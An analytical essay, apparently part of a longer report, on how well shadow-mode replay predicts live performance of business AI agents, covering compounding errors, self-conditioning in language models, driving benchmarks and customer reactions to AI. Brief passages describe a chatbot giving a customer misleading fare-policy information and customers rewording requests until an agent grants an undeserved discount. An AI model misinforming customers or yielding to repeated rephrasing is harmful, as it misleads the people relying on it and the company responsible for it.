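The pass rate was seven points higher with the templates than with the reacting user. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the templates making the accumulated requirements more explicit. They also took 320 cases that models had consistently failed and put all the user's facts and the final request into a single prompt, after which half passed. Where the model had to keep track of changing constraints, 81 percent passed, but where it had to question a goal that no longer made sense, only one case in 64 did. For some tasks, then, much of the difficulty lies in gathering and combining facts over several turns. A stepwise shadow run does part of this work for the agent, because the worker has already asked the questions.

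The agent passed 70 of 200 cases under replay and 73 with the reacting user. These similar totals do not show that the two methods agreed on individual cases. The verdict could have changed on as few as 3 cases, or on as many as 143 if no case passed under both methods.

Chen and colleagues looked for such changes by pairing models with opposite verdicts on the same scenario. They took a conversation from one model, the source, and reused it with the other, the target. In one version of the test, the target received the source's user turns but wrote its own replies, which corresponds to keeping the agent's turn in a shadow run. In the other version, the target received the source's whole conversation and wrote only the final reply, which corresponds to restoring the human's turns. As a control, models reused their own conversations.

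| What the target borrowed | Target's failures that became passes (source had passed) | Target's passes that became failures (source had failed) | Verdicts that changed in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's turns | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| Everything before the final reply | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0.0% |

Models that failed in their own conversations often passed in a better model's conversation, and those that passed in their own often failed in a worse model's. When both kinds of change occur, they partly cancel in the average, so a replay can produce nearly the right pass rate while giving the wrong verdict on many cases. A company that uses replay to learn which kinds of claim its agent can handle would be misled even if the overall pass rate were accurate.

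Chen and colleagues chose pairs with opposite verdicts, so the percentages are not base rates. If two models disagree on 20 percent of scenarios and borrowed user turns change half of those verdicts, replay would change 10 percent of all verdicts. It could also change verdicts in scenarios where the models agreed, which this test did not cover.

The control may also make the effect of borrowing look larger than it is. In the control, a model answers the user turns from its own earlier conversation again, and its verdict rarely changes. But some verdicts would differ between two fresh conversations with the same model, simply because the simulated user's phrasing varies. The pairs selected for having opposite verdicts include some of these chance differences. Replaying user turns from a second, fresh conversation with the same model would separate the effect of chance from the effect of the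 source model.

The effect could be larger or smaller in a shadow run, where the source is a human worker. TurnFlow's scenarios are deliberately difficult, so a verdict may change more easily there than in a routine claim. But every simulated user in a scenario follows the same planned stages, so a borrowed turn probably fits better than a doorstep photo fits a refund.

### Keeping the agent's own history while it matches

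Semi-online evaluation, the method from *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, uses the agent's own turn where its action exactly matches the record and the recorded turn everywhere else. For each past step *t*, the history that the agent sees contains this entry:

$$
h_t=\begin{cases}(o_t,\hat a_t,\hat\tau_t) & \text{if } \hat a_t=a_t\\[2pt] (o_t,a_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
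$$

Here *o* is the recorded screen, *a* the recorded action, *â* the agent's action and *τ̂* the agent's reasoning.

Keeping the agent's own reasoning raised the average share of exactly matching steps by 0.05 to 3.7 percentage points for all eight models in the paper's main comparison. In another experiment with one model, the share rose when the history contained more of the model's own correct steps, and recent steps helped more than early ones. An ordinary stepwise shadow run may therefore slightly understate how often an agent would choose the right action on a path it shares with the worker.

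The screens still come from the record, and a different but equally good action still counts as a mismatch. The history also keeps only the agent's actions that matched the record, so the score doesn't measure how the agent reacts to its own mistakes. In the parcel claim, the software would keep the agent's order lookup at step one along with its reasoning, perhaps that a refund is the quickest solution. At step two, the software would insert the worker's request for a photo. At step three, the agent would see its plan to refund followed by a request that contradicts it.

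The paper checks the method against AndroidWorld, a test in which agents operate apps that respond to them. Across six models, semi-online scores accounted for 62 percent of the variation in live success, compared with 48 percent for ordinary replay. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, was 0.77 instead of 0.66. Six models are too few to establish a difference of this size, and the improvement in rank correlation comes entirely from two models changing places. One completed 13 percent of the live tasks and the other 52 percent, yet the first scored higher under ordinary replay, 56.7 against 54.5. Under semi-online evaluation, the first scored 55.9 and the second 57.7. However, the paper's main comparison lists the second model's semi-online score as 54.8. With that figure, the two models would not change places, and the rank correlation would be the same as for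 ordinary replay. The paper describes semi-online evaluation as an approximation and not a substitute for full online evaluation.

### Is replay after a divergence a one-turn test with noise?

An opinion piece on shadow replay from tianpan.co makes the case against replay more bluntly, using an anecdote. A team replayed a week of recorded traffic through a new model and had a language model compare its replies with the old model's. The new model won 47 percent of the comparisons, although its vendor's tests had ranked it clearly higher, and the team almost abandoned the upgrade. The post attributes this result to the replay, because every user message after the first had been written in response to the old model. It calls a multi-turn replay in which the new model differs at turn one "a one-turn evaluation with extra noise".

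The anecdote only weakly supports this conclusion, because without a live comparison, a win rate of 47 percent could also mean that the vendor's tests were too favourable. But the argument holds for the agent's own path, and it also applies when the agent diverges later. If the agent first diverges at step five, the replay tests only the first five steps.

"Noise" is the less accurate part of the description. Averaging over many cases shrinks random noise but not bias, and the effect in TurnFlow is a bias because borrowed conversations moved verdicts towards those of the source model. The post also describes the bias as working against the new model, but the evidence from TurnFlow and from Zhu and colleagues shows that a recorded conversation can make a weak model look better, so a good replay score is as suspect as a bad one.

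The team in the anecdote could have checked its explanation by scoring the first replies separately. At turn one, both models answered the same real message, so the mismatch could not have affected the comparison. If the new model won clearly at turn one and lost only later, the recorded replies would be a likely cause. If it also won only 47 percent of the comparisons at turn one, the team would need another explanation.

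## Errors that build on earlier errors

Suppose the customer with the missing parcel has two recent orders, and the agent opens the wrong one at step one. In a stepwise shadow run, the software shows the agent the order that the worker opened at step two, so the agent continues with the right tracking page, photo and item, and a reviewer counts one error. A live agent would still have the wrong order open. It might then read the wrong tracking page, check the stock of the wrong item and ship it, getting all six steps wrong because of the first error.

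In a stepwise run, the agent never has to continue from its own mistakes, so the record doesn't show whether it would notice them, repair them or make them worse.

### How the cost grows with the length of a case

The same problem arises in imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert's recorded actions. The program learns from situations the expert reached, but then has to act in situations it reaches itself. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this makes errors compound, with a limit on the damage that grows with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem as

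$$C_{\text{agent}} \;\le\; C_{\text{expert}} + T^2\varepsilon$$

C is the average cost of a case with T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the share of situations the expert reached in which the program chooses a different action. In a stepwise shadow run, ε is one minus the agreement rate if every disagreement counts as an error.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) compares whole cases instead of single steps, and this idea gives a short proof. If the worker and the agent handle identical copies of a case, the copies stay identical, and cost the same, for as long as the agent chooses the worker's actions. The chance of a mismatch averages ε per step on the worker's path, so the chance of at least one mismatch in T steps is at most Tε. After a mismatch, the agent can lose at most one unit per step, or T in total, so its expected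 loss is at most T²ε. If the error rate is the same at every step, counting only the steps from the first mismatch onwards roughly halves this limit, to εT(T+1)/2.

Take an agent that errs at 2 percent of steps in twenty-step cases, independently from one step to the next. If it repairs each error before the next step, it takes 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 wrong steps per case on average. If one error spoils every later step, step t is right only when the agent has made no error up to and including t, which has probability 0.98 to the power t. The expected number of wrong steps is then

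$$\sum_{t=1}^{20}\left(1-0.98^{t}\right)\approx 3.7$$

The halved limit is 4.2 and the full limit is 8. At least one error occurs in 33 percent of cases, whether or not the agent repairs its errors.

| Steps per case | Wrong steps if the agent repairs each error | Wrong steps if one error spoils the rest | Cases with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 18% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 33% |
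| 40 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 55% |
| 80 | 1.6 | 40.7 | 80% |

Doubling the length of a case doubles the number of wrong steps if the agent repairs its errors, but more than triples that number if the errors persist. A stepwise shadow run would show 98 percent agreement in every row.

Ross and colleagues prove a smaller upper limit, uTε, on the added cost for tasks in which errors are recoverable. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant, and the limit grows in proportion to the length of the case. This follows from the performance difference lemma, because each of the agent's deviations adds at most u.

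However, ε in this second theorem is the error rate in situations the agent itself reaches. A shadow run measures the error rate in the worker's situations, which can be very different. An agent might err at 2 percent of steps on the worker's path and at half of all steps once it has opened the wrong order. Even if a good worker could rescue such cases, that does not justify using the shadow error rate as ε in the lower limit. DAgger, the training method Ross and colleagues propose, deals with this by having the expert label situations the learner has reached.

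### When length matters less, and when it matters more

Foster and colleagues argue that earlier theory made long tasks look harder to imitate than they are. They analyse a program trained on n recorded cases and show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its performance J satisfies

$$J_{\text{expert}} - J_{\text{program}} \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

R is the most that a whole case can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies the training could have chosen from. The number of steps does not appear in the limit. The result requires that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the expert's policy is among the candidates, and that training uses the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models. For the limit to be fully independent of length, neither R nor the variety of candidate policies can grow with the length of the case. The second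 condition usually holds when a program uses the same learned parameters at every step. If each step earns its own points, R grows with the length of the case, and the limit grows in proportion to the length, not its square.

The proof depends on counting cases that contain at least one mismatch. The share of such cases is the same whether the expert or the program is in charge, because both see the same situations up to the first mismatch. The bounds from fully matched shadow cases use the same reasoning.

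Foster and colleagues also trained programs to copy experts in a walking simulation and an Atari game. As the tasks became longer, the gap between program and expert stayed level or shrank slightly. Experiments with generated text gave broadly similar but less clear results.

The quadratic penalty can return when the expert's behaviour varies. If an expert chooses at random between actions and every step earns points, the number of recorded cases needed to imitate the expert well can grow with the square of the task's length. Human workers often vary like this, for example by asking some customers for a photo and others for a description.

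This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, whose theorem takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues show how training on an expert's records limits the difference between whole cases. Many business agents are general language models given instructions rather than trained on the records of the workers they shadow, so that guarantee does not cover them.

The case-level argument still applies to any agent. If each case either succeeds or fails, the agent's success rate can be lower than the worker's by at most the share of cases with a mismatch, which is 33 percent in the twenty-step example.

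Errors can compound much faster when actions are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle or the force of a robot's grip. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that as the number of steps grows, an imitator's error when it acts on its own can become exponentially larger than its error on the expert's data. For example, a deviation that grew by a fifth at each step would be 38 times as large after twenty steps. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial.

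When a program imitates an expert, its small errors can grow even in a stable system, where the effect of a disturbance dies away on its own. The proof uses two such systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections keep its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell the systems apart. A program that imitates well therefore risks applying the wrong corrections, which would make its small errors grow. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would fail to imitate either expert.

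This lower limit applies to programs whose actions change smoothly with the situation and contain at most a simple kind of randomness. In simulations, Simchowitz and colleagues got better results from diffusion policies, which can represent several different courses of action. Results improved further when the program carried out four or eight actions in a row before taking a new observation. Expert data that covers a wide enough range of situations also helps. In unstable systems, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings avoids exponential error growth in every case.

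Refunding, replacing and asking for a photo are discrete actions, so the exponential result does not directly apply to the parcel claim. It is more relevant to an agent that sets prices or order quantities every day, because small deviations are almost inevitable and tomorrow's stock depends on today's order.

### Models that err more after their own errors

The twenty-step example assumes that the agent's error rate stays at 2 percent until it makes a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a similar assumption. If a model gets each step right with constant probability p and never repairs an error, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is approximately

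$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 98 percent accuracy per step, half of all runs would still be free of errors after about 34 steps. At 99 percent, half would still be free of errors after about 69. A one-point difference in accuracy per step in a shadow run could double the length of case an agent can handle. But accuracy per step did not stay constant when Sinha and colleagues tested language models.

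They designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The main experiments used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

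Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying an earlier error forward could not by itself explain the drop. The growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could have caused it.

To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was entirely correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still almost perfect, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell steadily, even for these models. They call this "self-conditioning" and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation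 of a text will tend to continue a history of errors with more errors.

The entirely correct history closely resembles the worker's history in a stepwise shadow run. An agent whose earlier errors lead it to make more would therefore look better in the shadow run than in live use, even if its errors had no effect on customers or company systems. Semi-online evaluation would also hide this problem, because it leaves the agent's errors out of the history.

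However, when Sinha and colleagues switched on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, so that the models wrote out intermediate thoughts before answering, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not keep their accuracy stable. The Qwen3 models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task instead of for producing a likely continuation of the text. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the history, and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

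In this task, a model can ignore its earlier answers and add up the words' numbers again, because the words are still in the prompt. An agent that has refunded the wrong order can reconsider the claim, but the money has already left the account. Reasoning may therefore stop a model from imitating its earlier mistakes but still leave it in the harder situations those mistakes create.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, using failed runs annotated by other researchers. They estimate that similar behaviour appeared in roughly 20 percent of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, 33 percent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48 percent on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. In one WebShop failure, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Sinha and colleagues caution that judging whether a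 step was correct is subjective in these tasks. A repeated mistake can also have another cause, such as a search tool that never returns the right product.

### Whether agents repair their mistakes

The damage errors do in live use depends on how often the agent gets a case back on course. Suppose that in the twenty-step example the agent has a 2 percent chance of going wrong at each step while the case is on course, and also has a fixed chance of correcting it at each step once it is off course.

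| Chance of repair at each step | Wrong steps in a 20-step case | Wrong steps in a 40-step case |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.7 | 12.8 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 98% | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the agent is as reliable after a mistake as before it. Even a 50 percent chance of repair removes most of the compounding, so the number of wrong steps grows roughly in proportion to the length of the case. A stepwise shadow run measures the 2 percent error rate but not the chance of repair.

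Errors that build on earlier errors can reverse a comparison between agents. If one agent errs at 2 percent of steps while on track and has a 10 percent chance of recovering at each step after an error, it averages 2.2 wrong steps per twenty-step case. Another that errs at 4 percent but has a 50 percent chance of recovering averages only 1.4. In the shadow run, the first scores 98 percent and the second 96.

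Telling a model to check its work does not reliably solve the problem. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total at each turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. This helped Gemma3 models in the early turns, but the longer answers filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

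A model without reasoning did better when the prompt kept only the most recent turns, because the prompt then contained fewer of its past errors. This approach suits a running total, which needs only the last total and the next word. But a claims agent whose prompt no longer included its earlier refund might pay the customer twice.

However, business agents often receive signals that the arithmetic task did not provide. A payment system may reject a second refund, or a customer may write that the order number in the message is not hers. A live agent can use these signals to find its mistake. In a stepwise run they never arrive because the worker did not make the mistake, and in a free-running run the agent receives placeholder results instead. Shadow evaluation may therefore underestimate an agent that makes small mistakes but responds well to warnings.

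A company can test part of this ability before going live by adapting the experiment with artificial histories. It could take a recorded parcel claim, change the history so that the agent appears to have opened the wrong order, and check whether the agent's next proposal corrects the mistake. The planted mistakes need to resemble those the agent makes, and the later record has to be consistent with them. This test can show whether the agent notices the problem, but not whether the customer would accept the correction.

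### Evidence from driving

Self-driving research has the longest experience with compounding errors. Guan and colleagues trace the field back to ALVINN, an early neural network that turned images of the road into steering commands. Human driving data contains few examples of a car that has drifted out of position. When a network trained on that data causes a drift, it receives unfamiliar images and may steer worse, until the car leaves the route or hits something. To address this problem, the training data for ChauffeurNet, a later system, included artificial disturbances that gave the model examples of situations from which it had to recover.

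The field also has many systems with both open-loop and closed-loop scores, which research on business agents mostly lacks. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for 15 systems on two tests in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* NAVSIM, the open-loop test, scores a single four-second plan while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. In Bench2Drive, the closed-loop test, the system drives 220 short routes in a simulator with traffic that reacts to it. The Bench2Drive driving score combines the share of each route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations.

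Only eight of the systems had complete results on both tests. Wang and colleagues also looked at an older open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's. For that measure, they used seven systems, some of them different, and a stricter version of the closed-loop scoring.

| Open-loop measure | Systems | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
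| Distance from the human's path | 7 | −0.36 |
| NAVSIM's overall score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress along the route | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 8 | 0.71 |
| Keeping enough time before a possible collision | 8 | 0.59 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 8 | 0.45 |

A useful distance measure would have a strong negative correlation with driving score, because a smaller distance is supposed to mean better driving. The reported correlation of −0.36 is not statistically significant, and the seven pairs of values in the paper's table give only −0.14. UniAD came closest to the human's path but had the second-lowest driving score. Hydra-NeXt, which had the highest driving score, was fourth-closest.

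NAVSIM's overall score predicted closed-loop performance much better, though it still put some systems in the wrong order. SafeDrive ranked third on NAVSIM and had the best results on all three safety measures in the table, but came fifth in closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, since Bench2Drive penalises slow driving more heavily. DriveSuprim came first on NAVSIM and second on Bench2Drive, swapping places with SparseDriveV2.

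Wang and colleagues suggest that a "snowball effect" explains part of the remaining gap, but they do not test this. A car that drives slightly too slowly for four seconds loses little on NAVSIM. Over a whole route, the same car may miss a green light, wait through a red one, collect penalties for slowness and run out of time.

The correlation of 0.90 is also uncertain. With eight systems, a rough 95 percent interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. A single system's driving score can vary by about five points between runs, and the systems differ in their sensors, training data and architecture.

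For shadow runs, the agreement rate is the closest equivalent of the distance from the human's path, because both measure how closely a system matches a person. NAVSIM's overall score is more like a review that checks whether each proposal follows the rules and moves the case towards a resolution. The driving results suggest that such a review would predict live performance better than the agreement rate does, but those results come from a different task and from simulators.

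Open-loop results may also be more informative when the systems being compared are closely related. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at Waymo, the self-driving car company, tested models with the same architecture but different amounts of training compute. They report that prediction error on recorded trajectories fell along a power law as compute increased, and that failures in closed-loop simulation followed a similar curve. Each simulated drive lasted 30 seconds, with a new action every tenth of a second. A drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Because compute drove both trends, the study doesn't show that, of two models trained with equal compute, the one with lower prediction error would fail less often.

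Wang and colleagues write that the Waymo study found that this relationship does not hold across architectures, but that study did not test any others. Baniodeh and colleagues cite earlier studies that found no such transfer between different systems, and note that those systems also differed in size and training objective. The choice of measure also matters, since the 0.90 correlation for NAVSIM's overall score comes from systems with different architectures. By analogy, a company might trust a shadow run more for comparing two sizes of the same agent than for choosing between agents from different vendors, though how much more cannot be inferred from driving models.

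Even a good open-loop measure can become less reliable once developers optimise for it. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared driving systems before and after training to raise their NAVSIM scores. The smaller version of ReCogDrive improved from 0.863 to 0.905, but its planned paths became more jittery, and its compliance with the direction of traffic, which this version of the score ignores, fell from 0.980 to 0.967. This trade-off is not inevitable, since another system, NoRD, improved on both the score and most of the other measures. Zhu, Qu and colleagues also found that gains from such training can reverse in closed-loop driving when the software that carries out the plans changes. A vendor that tunes an agent to agree with the worker more often runs a similar risk, because the agreement rate does not measure how the agent behaves after a mistake.

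## Customers who behave differently toward a live agent

An agent that took the same action as the worker at every step, in the same words, could still get different results live if customers responded to it differently. The bounds from fully matched cases don't account for this. Suppose the agent in the parcel claim asks for a photo at step two, as the worker did. A customer who would have gone to the door and taken one for the worker might instead ask for a human or drop the claim.

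Customers may react to learning that they are talking to an AI. Even those who don't mind may be more or less patient, candid or talkative with it. They may act on something it tells them or learn over repeated contacts how to get more from it. A shadow record contains none of these changes because its customers dealt with a person.

### Identical actions, different replies

In symbols, the assumption behind those bounds is

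$$\Pr(\text{reply}\mid\text{history, action, agent acts})=\Pr(\text{reply}\mid\text{history, action, worker acts})$$

If customers respond differently to an agent than to a worker, a case can leave the recorded path even when the agent does exactly what the worker did. Suppose a customer replies three times during a case, and each reply has a 10 percent chance of differing in a way that matters because an agent is asking. Then only 0.9³, or 73 percent, of cases stay on the recorded path, even though the agreement rate in the shadow run was 100 percent. In the other 27 percent, the agent has to deal with replies that did not occur in the shadow run.

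If the agent introduces itself as an AI, its actions do not exactly match the worker's, because the worker never does this. A matching rule that skips greetings would hide the difference.

### Learning that the other party is an AI

*Machines versus Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) predates today's language models, but it isolates the effect of telling customers they are talking to a chatbot. The experiment randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a lender to highly structured sales calls from chatbots or human workers, who offered loan renewals on attractive terms. Chatbots that did not disclose their identity sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed its identity before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7 percent.

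Suppose a proficient worker sells to 20 of every 100 customers and an agent in shadow proposes the same lines throughout. On these results, the agent would also sell to about 20 if it didn't disclose that it was an AI, but to only about 4 if it disclosed this at the start, even though the shadow record would be the same in both cases.

Luo and colleagues found that customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect was weaker when the disclosure came later in the call or the customer had used AI before. It may therefore have shrunk as more people have used such systems. Customers also have more reason to stay in a conversation about a missing parcel than on an unsolicited sales call.

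Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 business and private customers in February and March 2026. Fifty percent considered their interactions easier when companies use generative AI, but 87 percent called the option of reaching a human essential. These answers do not show how many customers would leave a conversation with an AI agent, or what they would do if the agent worked well.

In a much larger experiment than the one on sales calls, an AI interviewer that disclosed at the start that it was an AI did at least as well as human recruiters. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with an AI voice agent (40,103), an interview with a human recruiter (13,557) or a choice between the two (13,396). The AI used the same interview guide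 as the recruiters, and human recruiters made every hiring decision.

| Share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI group did better even though 5 percent of its interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to an AI, and another 7 percent had technical problems. A shadow run alongside human recruiters would not have revealed these problems or the better overall result.

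Applicants' responses account for only part of the gain. The AI also covered more topics per interview, averaging 6.8 compared with 5.5 for the recruiters. The recruiters knew who had conducted each interview and gave higher scores after those by the AI. Leniency alone would probably have let in weaker candidates, but among applicants who accepted an offer, 60 percent from the AI group were still employed after a month, compared with 57 percent from the human group. According to the abstract of Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 version, the productivity of hired workers did not decline. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cautions that the experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one family of jobs.

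Given the choice, 78 percent of applicants picked the AI. The procedure may have inflated this share, because the AI called anyone who did not choose in time and asked for a decision during the call. Applicants who chose the AI had lower language and analytical scores than those who chose a human. If a company lets customers choose between a worker and an agent, the agent's live cases may therefore differ systematically from the mix in its shadow evaluation.

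### Candour, patience and wording

Jabarian and Henkel also compared what applicants said, using transcripts from 34,109 applications. Interviews with the AI contained more exchanges than interviews with recruiters, but applicants asked fewer questions and gave fewer short signals of attention, such as "uh-huh". Jabarian and Henkel suggest that the AI's consistent prompts and turn-taking encouraged fuller answers. An agent tested on recruiters' records would therefore have less information than it would get from its own interviews.

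In a survey after the interviews, applicants rated the conversation with the AI as less natural but reported similar levels of stress and comfort. About 3.3 percent of the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0 percent of the human group. Only 14 percent of the people who received the survey completed it, so these answers may not represent all applicants.

People respond less well when the AI asks them to do something unpleasant. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese consumer lender that calls borrowers who have missed a payment. In one experiment, the lender randomly assigned larger overdue debts either to human callers throughout or to AI callers on days two to five after the due date, with humans taking over on day six. By day five, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the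 human callers, after discounting later payments. The gap was 0.8 points on day 30 and still 0.7 points after a year. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were 1 to 2 points more likely to pay late on each of their next 12 monthly payments.

Human callers phoned more often than the AI, so Choi and colleagues also ran a comparison limited to the first call each borrower answered on the first day of contact. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds on the AI than on a human, but the AI's calls were 31 seconds shorter after adjusting for the time of day. The share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and the share who paid that day was 18 points lower.

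Among borrowers who promised to pay, the share who paid by the end of the day was also 20 percentage points lower if they had made the promise to an AI rather than a human. This comparison should have favoured the AI, because the lender counted only promises of same-day payment for the AI but counted promises of same-day or next-day payment for humans. However, borrowers choose whether to promise, so those who promised the AI may differ in other ways from those who promised a human.

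In a shadow run, a borrower might tell the worker that she will pay tonight. The worker and the agent might then both choose to record the promise and stop calling until tomorrow. The log would show a match and, often, a payment. If the agent had taken the call, the same promise would have been a weaker sign that she would pay.

Choi and colleagues cite research suggesting that people find it less unpleasant to break a moral rule in front of a machine. In the parcel claim, that could affect how honest customers are about whether a neighbour has the parcel. But the lender's AI was an older design with an obviously synthetic voice. It sorted borrowers' answers into seven categories and replied from scripts, so some of the difference is due to its poorer conversation, which a newer agent might avoid.

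*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a language-model customer service agent on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. The paper covers 647 workers and 680,676 chats from August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned workers either to handle all their chats themselves or to supervise the agent on standardised problems while handling the rest. Only 5.8 percent of chats were simple enough for the agent.

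On these chats, the agent and its supervisors received ratings 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale than workers alone. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with a rough 95 percent interval from −0.6 to 5.2. The increase was statistically significant in an analysis by hour but not in one by day. These results therefore don't establish that the agent solved problems as often as the workers did.

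Wang, Zhu and colleagues then matched 11,069 chats that the agent had started with similar chats that workers had handled alone. The supervising worker could take over a chat from the agent, or an algorithm could hand it to the worker.

| Course of the chat | Share of the agent's chats | Change in rating | Change in repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finishes alone | 35.0% | −0.86 | −0.6 points (not significant) |
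| Algorithm hands over a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.4 points (not significant) |
| Algorithm hands over a frustrated or doubtful customer | 8.6% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Worker steps in on own judgement | 12.3% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |

The top row comes closest to a case where the agent takes the same actions as a worker and gets a different response. The agent and the workers followed the same standard procedures, and customers came back about equally often, but customers rated the agent much lower. The agent's chats were also much faster. (The paper reports a 64.6 percent reduction, but that figure is a difference in logarithms and corresponds to about 48 percent.) Wang, Zhu and colleagues think customers disliked the agent's style of communication. The experiment did not vary style separately from the disclosure that the agent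 was an AI, so the lower ratings could also reflect a dislike of dealing with an AI.

The matched comparisons are also weaker evidence than the 0.41-point drop, because they group chats by how they went, which is known only after a chat has begun. Chats that the agent finished alone were probably easier than average, which would make low ratings more surprising. The frustrated customers had already become unhappy, and their matched counterparts may not have been, so the agent may have caused less than the full 0.93-point drop.

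Customers in these chats tended to show frustration late. By the time the algorithm detected it, they had been through several unproductive exchanges, and the workers who took over sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than after other handovers. A shadow record would contain the worker's conversation from the first message, before this frustration had built up.

### Acting on what the agent said

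A customer who believes an agent's mistaken answer may spend money or make plans before anyone corrects it. This happened in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. But the reply linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

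Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto that day for 794.98 Canadian dollars and a return flight five days later for 845.38. He applied for the reduced fare on 17 November and wrote to the airline repeatedly over the following months. In February an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected this and found the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. It found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and did not have to check one part of the site against another. It also accepted that he would not have flown at the last minute if he had known he would have to pay full fare. It awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, and $812.02 in total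 with interest and fees.

If the chatbot had been running in shadow, a reviewer who knew the fare policy could have caught the false sentence. The record would not have contained the two bookings, because Moffatt would have acted on a worker's answer. He might have claimed the reduced fare before flying, or stayed at home. The reviewer would have counted one wrong reply without seeing what it would cost Moffatt or the airline.

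A later conversation with a person may not correct the mistake. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada on 11 November, and according to him a representative quoted about 380 dollars per flight. There was no evidence that they discussed whether he could apply after travelling. Someone who read only the record of that call could easily have taken it for a routine question about prices.

Customers can also rely on statements that a reviewer would pass. If the agent in the parcel claim writes that a replacement birthday present "should arrive by Friday", the customer may decide not to buy another one. The worker might have written "within a week", in which case the customer would have gone to a shop. Relying on the agent can also help the customer, for instance if it suggests checking with a neighbour and she finds her parcel there.

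### Learning how to get more from the agent

A customer who gets a refusal can ask again in different words. Suppose an agent grants 5 percent of requests for an undeserved discount, and each attempt is independent. A customer who tries ten times has about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If she finds a wording that reliably works, she can reuse it and tell her friends. A shadow run might measure the 5 percent rate, but only on requests that customers had phrased for a human.

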